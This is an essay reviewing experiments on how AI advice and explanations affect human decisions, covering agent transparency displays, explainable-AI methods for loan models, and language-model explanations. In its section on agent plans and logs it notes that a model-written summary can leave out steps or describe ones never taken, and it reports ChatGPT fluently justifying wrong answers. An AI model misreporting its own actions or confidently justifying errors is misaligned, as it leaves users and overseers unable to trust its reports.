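People who see only an AI's answer often stop asking whether they know enough to give one themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. Everyone answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some participants could also get an answer from a language model.

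Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately made the advice wrong by choosing details that online texts rarely mention and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got them wrong almost every time. People therefore had nothing to gain from giving up their own judgement, though doing so may be sensible when an adviser is reliable.

In the first two experiments, access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 36% to 6% and from 44% to 3%. The other three experiments added stakes for half the participants, who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The fifth experiment, Study 4, displayed the advice automatically, while in the others participants had to request it.

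| | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as supplying answers where people would otherwise have given none. Across the groups without stakes, 27.5% of responses were correct without AI and 9.2% with it. Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and when there were no stakes, the average rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it.

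Having money at stake helped a little in Study 3. Participants with stakes requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those without. But the figures in the table imply that participants with stakes lost about 36 cents each over the six questions when they had an AI, compared with about 3 cents when they didn't.

These results come from an adviser that was almost always wrong, and people may be right to decline less often when the adviser is usually correct. Marcoccia and colleagues also compared giving people a bare answer with giving them no AI, so their experiments show how strongly an answer can affect people, but not whether a fuller display would make them more careful.

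### How action information could expose an error

A line reading "Sources consulted: none" under the film answers might have made some participants hesitate. It would have shown that the system had no particular basis for the answers, though not that they were wrong.

Action information can do more when the person knows something the system doesn't. Suppose an agent recommends sending an unmanned boat to search a stretch of coast for a suspicious vessel. Each item on the display gives the operator a different chance to notice a mistake:

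- **Goal:** the agent is trying to find the vessel as fast as possible, but the commander has just said that staying unseen matters more.
- **Inputs:** the agent used the radar data and the weather forecast, but not this morning's patrol report.
- **Steps:** it compared three of the five available vehicles.
- **Current plan:** the boat will pass through an area that is now closed.
- **Projected outcome:** the boat will arrive in 40 minutes, but the operator expects the vessel to leave in 20.

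In each of these cases, the operator must compare the display with something else, such as an order, a report or a map. An operator with no outside knowledge would find nothing wrong with any of the five lines. Omissions are harder to notice than false entries, because the operator must remember that the patrol report exists to notice that it is missing. A designer can make omissions easier to notice by listing the inputs that the system did not use.

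The same display can mislead. If the system misread the radar data at the start, its recommendation would be wrong, but a long and accurate list of completed steps might still make its work look careful.

### Choosing between an agent's plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) used a task much like the boat example. Participants played an operator directing several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, an agent offered a preferred plan and a backup, and the participant chose between them. The preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

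Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the basic plan, such as a sector search by a particular boat. The second added the agent's reasoning, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The third added the agent's uncertainty, such as a note that it could not tell how fog would affect speed.

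Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted correct plans and rejected wrong ones. The last column below combines the two rates with the agent's accuracy of five in eight.

| Display | Correct plan accepted | Wrong plan rejected | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

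Participants became better at telling good plans from bad ones, not just more willing to accept or reject them. A rough calculation from these averages shows sensitivity (d′) rising from 0.83 to 1.57 and then to 2.10, while bias (c) stays between −0.17 and −0.34. Mercado and colleagues also found that neither workload nor response time increased with the fuller displays.

This is one of the strongest results in the field, but it provides little evidence about action information. All three displays included the plan, so the improvements came from adding reasoning and uncertainty to it. No display added uncertainty without reasoning.

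The conditions also made wrong recommendations easier to catch because, according to Bhaskara, the facts the agent displayed in support of them were always accurate. Participants could therefore rely on those facts and look for conflicts with their orders and intelligence messages. A wrong recommendation would be harder to catch if the AI adviser also displayed a false fact.

Two other Army experiments in Bhaskara's review found that adding more information could undo the benefit of showing an agent's reasoning. In the first, by Wright and colleagues, an agent recommended changes to a convoy's route. Participants who saw the reason for a recommendation, such as dense fog in the area, accepted fewer wrong recommendations than those who saw only the recommendation. A third display also showed when the agent had received the report, which is information about an input. Participants with this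 display accepted more wrong recommendations than those who saw the reason alone, and did not differ significantly from those who saw no reason. The age of a fog report is useful in principle, since fog clears, but Wright and colleagues thought that it made the situation more ambiguous. Participants may have resolved the ambiguity by accepting the agent's recommendation.

In the other experiment, participants guided a simulated team of soldiers and a robot from checkpoint to checkpoint. They used less fuel when the display explained the routes than when it only coloured them by cost. When the display also included a graph of how each route would affect resources over the whole mission, they used more fuel than with the explanation alone, and no other result improved. Battery use showed no such differences.

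### Monitoring robots and ships

Other experiments measured situation awareness by asking people to watch an agent and answer questions about it. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a simulated ground robot that travelled with a squad of soldiers. The experiment assigned 15 students to each of three displays. The first had icons for the state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second added coloured zones on the map that marked helpful or hazardous terrain, signal conditions and shelling. The third also showed the robot's prediction of the resources it would have left at the end, and used opacity to mark uncertain zones.

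The students answered each of eight questions 18 times. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, those with status icons alone scored 31%, those with zones 86%, and those with zones and projections 79%. The icons-only group scored low mainly because they could not see any zones, so the right answer for them was "I don't know". Boyce and colleagues considered the comparison unfair and left such questions out of the main analysis.

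On the four questions in that analysis, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. The displays differed significantly when all four questions were tested together (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly on any single question. Adding projections and uncertainty to the zones made no measurable difference (p = 0.978). Average workload was 38, 37 and 41 on a 100-point scale, and these differences were not significant. With 15 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so it could have missed small benefits or drawbacks.

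If only one group sees the expected battery level, that group will naturally do better on a question about it, so a test of this kind can end up testing only reading. A later experiment with the squad robot, by Selkowitz and colleagues, gives better evidence. Bhaskara reports that people who saw projected outcomes answered questions about those outcomes more accurately than people who saw only status and reasoning. They also did better on questions about the robot's reasoning, even though both groups could see that reasoning. Knowing what the robot expected to happen seems to have helped them understand why it acted as it did. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores no longer differed significantly from those with the simpler displays.

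In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024), 34 professional ship navigators interpreted the output of a system that steers a vessel away from collisions and shallow water. They saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, on four displays that showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

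Fuller displays improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. Complex traffic normally made the situation harder to understand, but the fuller displays cancelled out that effect on questions about the system's reasoning. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also included its reasoning. A few extra seconds could matter in a crowded strait, though they hardly matter on the open sea with another ship far away.

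*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) found that participants preferred the layers of information that helped them project what would happen next. But the layers did not improve every level of situation awareness, and participants tended to become passive in their decisions.

People can also take in the information on a display without making better decisions. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), participants used an automated aid to help work out which of several ships was hostile and how it was behaving. Their response times indicated that they had processed the added information about the aid's reasoning, but their accuracy did not improve. Once participants had picked the right ship, they identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so the added information may have covered what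 they could already see.

### What the reviews found

Bhaskara's 2017 review covered five experiments, including those on vehicle plans, convoys and the squad robot. Showing the system's reasoning tended to improve performance, but also showing projected outcomes or uncertainty did not reliably improve it further. None of the three experiments that measured subjective workload found a difference, and only one of three found longer response times. Only one experiment measured situation awareness.

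van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched more widely and found 17 experiments in safety-critical fields, more than half of them military. They grouped the experiments by what participants had to do.

The benefits were clearest in the six experiments where people responded to an agent's proposals, the arrangement most like having an AI adviser. Three found that people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones, and none found that decisions became less accurate. Response times rose in one experiment, fell in two and stayed the same in another. In a further experiment, airline pilots checked the proposed plans less when they had more information, which could mean that they worked more efficiently or that they trusted the plans too readily.

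Results were also fairly positive in the five experiments where people supervised an agent and could take over. In the six experiments where people only monitored an agent, the effects were unclear, and few of these experiments measured performance.

Nine of the 17 experiments measured situation awareness, and they found either an improvement or no effect. The result could depend on how researchers measured it. In one experiment, a fuller display improved people's answers to factual questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness. Workload increased in only two experiments. One of these measured workload by how long people looked at the display, and in the other the increase seemed to come from having more text to read.

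The two reviews cover some of the same Army research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because the studies reported their statistics too differently. They call the evidence as a whole "promising", which seems about right for displays that combine several kinds of information but is too generous for action information alone.

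### Separating "what" from "why"

In all 17 experiments, each display kept the information from the previous one and added more. A typical experiment compared a plan alone, a plan with reasons, and a plan with reasons and projected outcomes. This design measures what reasons add to a plan and what outcomes add to a plan with reasons. It does not measure what the plan adds to a bare recommendation, or what outcomes add when people see no reasons. Chen and colleagues had suggested that an operator short of time might need only the action and its outcome, but Bhaskara noted in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

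The order in which researchers add information can also affect which type appears useful. Suppose that a list of inputs and a list of reasons would each be enough to show that an agent had ignored a patrol report. People would catch the error with whichever list researchers added first, so the second would appear useless.

An experiment with four groups avoids this problem. One group sees only the recommendation, and the other three also see action information, an explanation, or both, respectively. Researchers can then measure the effect of each type alone and check whether the two effects overlap. The 2024 vehicle experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues used this kind of design to separate transparency from confidence. A simpler design compares each type separately with the bare recommendation, but it does not measure the effect of showing both.

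Some experiments in the 2022 review come close to testing action information alone. In research on unmanned aircraft, operators had better situation awareness and lower workload when the display included an aircraft's past, present or projected flight path, or when they could exchange plain messages with it about what it could do. They also began evasive manoeuvres sooner. A flight path is almost purely action information, since it shows where the aircraft is going but not why.

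Another experiment tested the effect of stating the expected outcome. People supervised a small robot that announced what it saw and did, for example that it was turning left because of an obstacle on the right. Some versions also stated that the turn would avoid a collision. This addition did not improve awareness or performance, perhaps because the reason for turning away from an obstacle is obvious.

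The most informative tests took place in simulated nuclear control rooms with licensed operators. Skraaning and Jamieson's *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three of them. In the first two, the displays showed the activity of automatic controllers next to the pumps, valves and other components they controlled, and operators also received spoken feedback. Operators responded faster to faults and detected more deviations. Their reported awareness improved only when the feedback covered why something had failed as well as what had failed. This is one of the few direct comparisons of "what" with "what and why".

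In the third experiment, an automated agent took over the plant's start-up procedure. Some operators had extra screens that showed the agent's current step, its next and past actions, and any alerts. The other operators had to work out what the agent was doing from the plant's readings. The extra screens did not improve awareness, workload or success in the start-up, and operators with the screens detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information.

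van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the agent and the plant, and that the separate screens drew their attention away. This would also account for the better results with flight paths and component displays, both of which placed the information where the operator was already looking. The explanation fits the pattern, but the experiments also differed in how much of the work the automation did. To test it, researchers would have to show the same agent's activity both on the plant diagram and on a separate screen.

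### Plans and logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent that books travel or edits a company's software can produce the same kinds of information as the agent in the control room. It can present a plan before it starts, list each step as it works, and log the pages it opens, the files it changes and the commands it runs. The 2022 review covers research only up to January 2021, before such agents came into use, so its findings apply to them only by analogy.

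The control-room result is the closest comparison, and it suggests that a log in a separate panel may not help. Someone who reads 200 completed steps may have less time to check whether the software works or the flight is booked for the right day. Explanations in the nurse-scheduling study similarly drew attention away from the shift plan.

A user who reads an agent's plan to book the cheapest flight can correct the goal before the agent spends any money. A log comes too late to prevent the purchase, but the user can learn from it that the agent never opened the calendar it was supposed to check. A log recorded automatically by the software is better evidence of what the agent did than a summary written by the model, because the model can leave out a step or describe one it never took.

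A useful experiment on these displays would give people the agent's finished work alone, with the plan, with the log, or with both. It would include errors that the log reveals, such as never opening the calendar, and errors that it doesn't, such as opening the calendar but misreading it. If people with the log caught more of the first kind but fewer of the second than people without it, the log would be drawing their attention away from the work. An overall accuracy score could hide this effect.

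## Showing why: features, examples and counterfactuals

In Mercado and colleagues' vehicle experiment, people rejected more wrong plans when they could see the agent's reasons, and the facts in those reasons were always accurate. A bank that wants to show reasons has to compute them from its loan model, and they can be incomplete or wrong. The three common forms of explanation are feature attributions, which show how much each fact counted; examples, which show similar past cases; and counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the prediction.

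### Three explanations of one prediction

Suppose a simple loan model uses three facts about an applicant. It calculates the log-odds of repayment, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of repayment divided by the chance of non-repayment:

log-odds = 0.4 + 0.9 × income − 1.2 × debt + 0.3 × years in job

The model measures each input in standard deviations from the average applicant. This applicant has an above-average income (1), high debt (1.5) and a fairly new job (−1). The total is 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.8 − 0.3 = −0.8, which corresponds to a 31% chance of repayment. The adviser therefore predicts "will not repay" with 69% confidence, and the lender might see one of these explanations:

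| Form | On the lender's screen |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Income +0.9, debt −1.8, years in job −0.3 |
| Examples | Two past applicants with similar income, debt and years in job. Neither repaid. |
| Counterfactual | The prediction would be "will repay" if debt were below 0.83. |

For a model this simple, the attribution is each input multiplied by its weight. These contributions explain why this applicant's log-odds differ from the average applicant's, which are 0.4 (a 60% chance of repayment). Suppose the bank instead compares the applicant with a typical applicant for large loans, who has an income of 1.5, debt of 0.5 and average years in the job. That person's log-odds are 1.15, and the contributions become −0.45 for income, −1.2 for debt and −0.3 for years in the job. Income now counts against the applicant, although it counted in their favour in the comparison with the average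 applicant. Both comparisons are accurate, so the lender needs to know which one is being used.

The counterfactual comes from solving the equation for one input. With income and years in the job unchanged, the log-odds are 1.0 − 1.2 × debt, which reaches zero when debt is about 0.83. If the average applicant spends 25% of income on debt payments, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, this applicant spends 40%, and the prediction would change if that share fell below about 33%. A value of 1.89 for income or 1.67 for years in the job would also change the prediction. The designer has to choose which of these changes to show, and an applicant can pay off debt more easily than add years in the job.

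A counterfactual about the prediction can also mislead a lender about the decision. The model switches to "will repay" when the chance of repayment reaches 50%, which happens when debt payments fall to 32% of income. But the lender gains $1,500 if the loan is repaid and loses $6,000 if it isn't, so it needs at least an 80% chance of repayment to avoid losing money on average. To reach 80%, debt payments would have to fall to about −0.32, or 22% of income. A lender who approved the loan at 32% would lose money on average.

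To find examples, the system measures how much each past applicant differs from this one and shows the most similar. A simple distance measure gives a difference of one standard deviation in job tenure the same weight as one in debt, although debt counts four times as much in the model. Which similar cases the system shows also matters. If the 31% is right, about three in ten such applicants repaid, and showing only two who didn't would leave out the ones who did. Showing the ten most similar cases with their outcomes would let the lender compare the adviser's 69% with the share who didn't repay.

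### When nobody can read the model

A bank's real model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that nobody can write out as three weights. Designers then often use Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, set out how they work. A program starts with no facts about the applicant, reveals the facts one at a time, and records how much each one changes the prediction. The order affects the result, so the program averages over all possible orders. For fact i, the contribution is:

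φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of facts, S is a set of facts already revealed, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the average prediction when the program has only those facts. For the three-input model above, with the average applicant as the comparison, the formula gives the same +0.9, −1.8 and −0.3.

Averaging over the orders in which facts are revealed gives a less useful answer when facts act together. Suppose a different model subtracts 2 from the log-odds only if an applicant has both high debt and a new job. For an applicant with both, the program assigns the whole −2 to whichever fact it reveals second, so each fact averages −1. A lender might conclude that paying off the debt would add 1 to the log-odds. It would add 2, because the model subtracts nothing for a new job alone.

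The calculation is also too long to do exactly. With 30 facts there are more than a billion combinations, so a widely used program called KernelSHAP tests a sample of them and fits a simple additive model to the results. The program also needs a value to stand in for each fact not yet revealed. This can be a fixed reference value or one taken from other applicants, but mixing applicants' values may produce impossible people, such as a 25-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list several such choices and note that they can produce quite different attributions for the same prediction.

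Counterfactuals have the advantage that the program can check them by running the opaque model on the altered application and confirming that the prediction changes. The program may still miss a smaller or more realistic change. Past cases used as examples are real, but the model may not treat them as similar to the current application.

Even a perfect explanation shows only why the model made its prediction. If a clerk entered the debt as 1.5 when it was 0.5, a contribution of −1.8 correctly describes what the model did with a false number. A lender who knows the applicant's debts could catch the error, but one who doesn't might find the reason convincing.

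### Checking or persuasion

Those two lenders illustrate two ways an explanation can affect a decision. One is checking, which researchers have mostly hoped for. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe how a user should become more sceptical of a prediction if the explanation conflicts with it. The other is persuasion, in which advice becomes more convincing simply because reasons accompany it.

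Suppose a lender thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that an applicant won't repay. An AI that is right for 75% of applicants who repay and 75% of those who don't then predicts "will not repay". This should triple the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%, so the lender still expects repayment. If a persuasive explanation then doubles the odds to 6 to 4, or 60%, the lender switches to the AI's prediction, whether that prediction is right or wrong.

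With checking, the effect depends on what the lender finds. Confirming the debt in the file raises the odds of non-repayment, and finding the clerk's mistake lowers them. The two mechanisms therefore predict different results:

| | When the advice is correct | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Acceptance rises or stays the same | Error recovery rises |
| Persuasion | Acceptance rises | Error recovery falls |

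In signal detection terms, an explanation that helps people check advice increases their sensitivity, while one that only persuades them shifts their bias towards acceptance. Either can raise overall accuracy, so researchers need separate results for correct and wrong advice to distinguish the two effects.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies of tasks in which each decision was either right or wrong. People who had AI advice with explanations were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people with no support (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who had AI advice without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these effects are 5.2 and 0.9 points. Most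 of the benefit evidently came from the AI's predictions.

The 0.09 estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants after the experiment began. In studies at low risk, explanations improved accuracy over AI advice alone by 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect was 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, but leaving them out lowered the overall estimate to 0.07, with an interval that included zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

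The results for the three forms were:

| Form | Effect compared with AI advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

A direct test found no reliable difference among the three forms of explanation (p = 0.49), although only feature attribution had an effect significantly different from zero. Its interval lies entirely within the other two, which are wider because they are based on fewer data. A bank therefore can't use this evidence to choose between attributions and counterfactuals.

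In some of the studies in Haag's comparison with AI advice alone, the people without explanations also saw a confidence score, so those studies measured what explanations add to advice that already comes with a score. If the score had already helped people, the pooled figure may understate what explanations add to a recommendation alone. Haag also left out studies that showed explanations only after the decision, when they might help people learn for later cases.

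Schemmer and colleagues found a similar average effect four years earlier, 0.07, from only 11 comparisons. The results varied so much that they expected the true effect in a new study to fall anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74. In Haag's larger collection, five unusual results accounted for most of the variation, and without them the average was 0.10. The effect therefore seems to be small in most studies, rather than a mix of large benefits and large harms that average out.

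However, Haag's measure combines cases where the AI's advice was correct with cases where it was wrong, so a gain of 0.09 could come from people checking the advice a little or from their being swayed a good deal by an AI that is usually right.

### Medical students and wrong advice

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, separated the two kinds of case. They recruited 257 students in the clinical years of a Chinese medical school and gave each student 15 patient descriptions. For each patient, the students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right choice. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model, and could revise their answers. Half the students also saw a written explanation of the advice. The AI was right in 73% of cases, while the students had scored 62% on similar questions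 on their own.

Accuracy in this experiment means the average percentage that students placed on the correct drug:

| | Without explanation | With explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points |

Over all cases, the gain was 0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9, or about 3.3 points. The explanations worked by the usual measure, but they made the students worse at resisting the AI's errors, as we would expect if they persuaded students rather than helped them check the advice. On the averages in the table, explanations multiplied the odds in the AI's favour by roughly 2.1 when it was right and 1.6 when it was wrong. If the students had mainly been checking the advice, the second figure would have been below 1.

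The harm was greatest among students who had started with the right answer. When the AI then gave wrong advice, those without an explanation placed 35.7% on the correct drug, compared with 21.3% for those with one. Students who had started with a wrong answer benefited about as much from an explanation when the AI was right, placing 88.4% on the correct drug with one and 74.6% without.

*AI Transparency Paradox*, an earlier draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, reported the two main effects as +4.3 and −4.6 points for the same number of decisions. The directions of these effects are more certain than their exact sizes.

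Khanna and colleagues account for the results with a model in which each explanation multiplies the weight of the advice by exp(λ × q), where q is how good the explanation seems and λ is how much that sways the reader. They assume that a language model's explanations seem equally good whether its advice is right or wrong, so q doesn't help readers tell right advice from wrong. They also estimate how accurate the students would have had to believe the AI was to change their answers as much as they did. When the AI was right, the estimate was 88.2% with explanations, 15.2 points above the AI's true accuracy, and 83.9% without them. Most of the excess trust was therefore not caused by the explanations.

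Other experiments with written explanations had similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not measurably help people tell correct advice from wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

Reasons helped people reject bad plans in the vehicle experiment but did not help medical students reject bad prescriptions. One likely cause is that the vehicle operators could compare the agent's reasons with their own orders and intelligence messages. The students had the same description of the patient as the AI, so they could check its reasons only against their own medical knowledge, which was weaker than the AI's on average. Loan officers are more like the operators if they have met the applicant and read the original documents, and more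 like the students if they see only the data that went into the model.

### Explaining only confident advice

If explanations help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong, one remedy is to show them only when the AI's confidence is above a threshold, as Khanna and colleagues propose. They calculate from existing data that this would raise accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 for explaining everything, but no student used such a system.

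The calculation doesn't support the proposal, because a threshold can't protect people from errors if the AI is almost as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Khanna and colleagues describe the threshold both as 85% confidence and as the 85th percentile of confidence, which would normally be different cut-offs. About 52% of cases were above it, and the AI was right in 74.4% of those, hardly more than its overall 73%.

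The 4.4-point gain also appears to be an average over only the cases with an explanation. It equals 0.744 × 6.8 − 0.256 × 2.5, where 6.8 and 2.5 are the estimated benefit and harm under the policy. Since only 52% of cases would get an explanation, the gain over all cases would be about 2.3 points, which is less than the 3.3 from explaining everything. Their perfect-foresight benchmark, in which only correct advice comes with an explanation, has the same problem. They report a gain of 6.3 points, but only 73% of cases would get an explanation, so overall accuracy would rise by 4.6 points.

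Showing explanations only above a confidence threshold might still work for an AI whose confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A bank would have to test whether its AI's confidence does this, and then test the policy itself, because lenders would soon notice that explanations appear only with confident predictions. They would then take a missing explanation as a warning, and might trust the advice even more when an explanation is present.

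Khanna and colleagues also tested whether showing the AI's uncertainty would limit the harm. Some students saw a single recommended drug, and others saw the AI's two leading options with percentages, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the first group and 6.6 in the second. Khanna and colleagues conclude that the percentages made the harm worse, but the 3.5-point difference could easily be chance, since their reported standard errors imply that it has a standard error of about 3.2. Among students who had explanations, those who also saw percentages still did better when the AI was wrong, placing 11.6% on the correct drug compared with 7.3% for those who saw a single drug.

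### More certain but no more accurate

Persuasion should make people more confident in their decisions even when the decisions are no better. With explanations, the medical students did become more confident, concentrating their percentages on fewer drugs whether the AI was right or wrong.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found a similar effect with feature attributions. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews using data on fraud, credit and other risks. Participants saw the model's score and, in most reviews, a bar chart of Shapley values with short written reasons. The researchers tested eight ways of calculating the values while keeping the layout the same. None made participants more accurate than they were without an explanation, but explanations consistently made them more confident.

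The experiment also tested the scores that computer scientists use to rank explanations. One score measures how quickly the model's certainty falls when a program removes the facts that the explanation ranks highest. Another measures whether the explanation concentrates on a few facts. These scores poorly predicted how clear the analysts found an explanation or how confident they felt. A bank therefore has little reason to expect better decisions if it picks the explanation method with the best technical score.

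In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered a question, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation, and could revise their own answer at each step. Seeing the AI's answer improved their accuracy to 49.8%. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8%, but average confidence had risen from 3.61 to 3.81. Participants had plenty of room to improve, because the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, and they knew this.

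*Knowing (not) to know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who had seen explanations of the AI's logic judged their own performance more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened only when the explanations showed that the AI's logic differed from their own, which made them less confident. The lower confidence corrected overconfidence, but it could also affect people who were performing well. Explanations may therefore be more useful when they show reasoning that differs from the person's own.

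### Trust and responsibility

Persuasion may work partly by changing how people see the adviser. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to decide whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw an AI's prediction and could then change their answer. About half also saw a bar chart of Shapley values. The model was 98% accurate in testing, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that it was wrong on half of the 12 cars.

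Participants made an average of 0.6 helpful switches, from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one, and 1.0 harmful switches, from a right first answer to the AI's wrong one. This deliberately weakened AI therefore reduced their accuracy.

After the task, participants rated how transparent the AI was, how competent it was, and how far it was responsible for the outcome. Those with the bar chart rated it as more transparent. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how perceived transparency was related to harmful switches:

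| Path from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who felt they understood it made fewer harmful switches. This negative direct path is consistent with people checking the advice. But people who found the AI transparent also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more harmful switches. Trust is the more familiar explanation. The link with responsibility suggests that a lender who sees a full set of reasons may feel that the system has made the decision and so take less care over it.

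These figures describe the effects of perceiving the AI as transparent, rather than of being shown an explanation. The bar chart raised perceived transparency by only 0.192, and multiplying this by the total of 0.173 gives an effect on harmful switches of about 0.03. The direct correlation between having the chart and making harmful switches was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. Participants also gave their ratings after the task, so some may have rated the AI as competent because they had followed it. The experiment offers a plausible account of how explanations persuade, but it does not show that the chart did much harm.

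### When the explanation itself is wrong

An explanation can misrepresent the model whether or not the advice is right. Suppose a loan model rejects an applicant mainly because of her postcode, but the lender sees an approximate explanation that gives debt as the main reason. The lender checks her debt, finds that it is high, and accepts the advice with more confidence, without having considered whether her postcode was a good reason to reject her.

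*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes how a poor explanation for a wrong answer can alert people to the error, while a credible one can lead them to accept it. Making explanations more fluent or plausible without making them more accurate could therefore make wrong answers harder to spot.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes three earlier experiments that deliberately gave people incorrect explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that such explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at identifying birds. In a study of architectural styles by Spitzer and colleagues, incorrect explanations reduced people's accuracy both when they used the AI and when they later worked without it. Cabitza and colleagues found a similar pattern with logic puzzles.

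Those experiments compared explanations that were clearly right with ones that were clearly wrong, but an approximation is usually somewhere in between. Baer and colleagues therefore tested several degrees of correctness. Their 200 participants saw graphs of invented data and predicted whether a simulated AI would label each one A or B. Highlighting on each graph was meant to show the part the AI had used. For one group the highlighting matched that part completely, and for the others it overlapped by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs, learning the AI's label after each, and then predicted 20 more without being told the labels.

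Participants predicted the AI less accurately at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Small inaccuracies may therefore do little harm, but we can't tell from this experiment how much inaccuracy a bank could tolerate, because it measured whether people could predict the AI, not whether they could decide when to follow it.

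Participants' ratings of their own understanding matched their performance only when the highlighting was completely correct. When the explanations were flawed, people who felt they understood the AI predicted its behavior no better than those who didn't. A bank that asked its lenders whether the explanations made sense would therefore not discover the flaw.

Even with perfect (100%) highlighting, only some participants predicted the AI's labels much better than chance, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A lender in that position could guess what the adviser would recommend for the next applicant, but couldn't tell whether the reason for the recommendation was good.

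## Showing why in words: explanations from language models

A language model can explain a loan model's prediction without calculating Shapley values or otherwise testing the loan model. Given an applicant's file and the prediction "will not repay", it might write that debt payments take 45% of income and that eight years in the same trade don't make up for two missed payments. A lender can read this more easily than a bar chart, but it isn't based on any measurement of how much the debt affected the prediction.

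Some systems combine the two methods by having a language model turn Shapley values into sentences. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes work by Martens and colleagues in which these explanations greatly improved people's understanding of a model's reasoning but did not change how often they agreed with the model.

More often, a language model generates the explanation directly, word by word, to fit the text so far. It can do this for wrong answers as well as right ones. While preparing an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. ChatGPT wrote a fluent paragraph every time, and only three of the 12 paragraphs for wrong answers contained contradictions.

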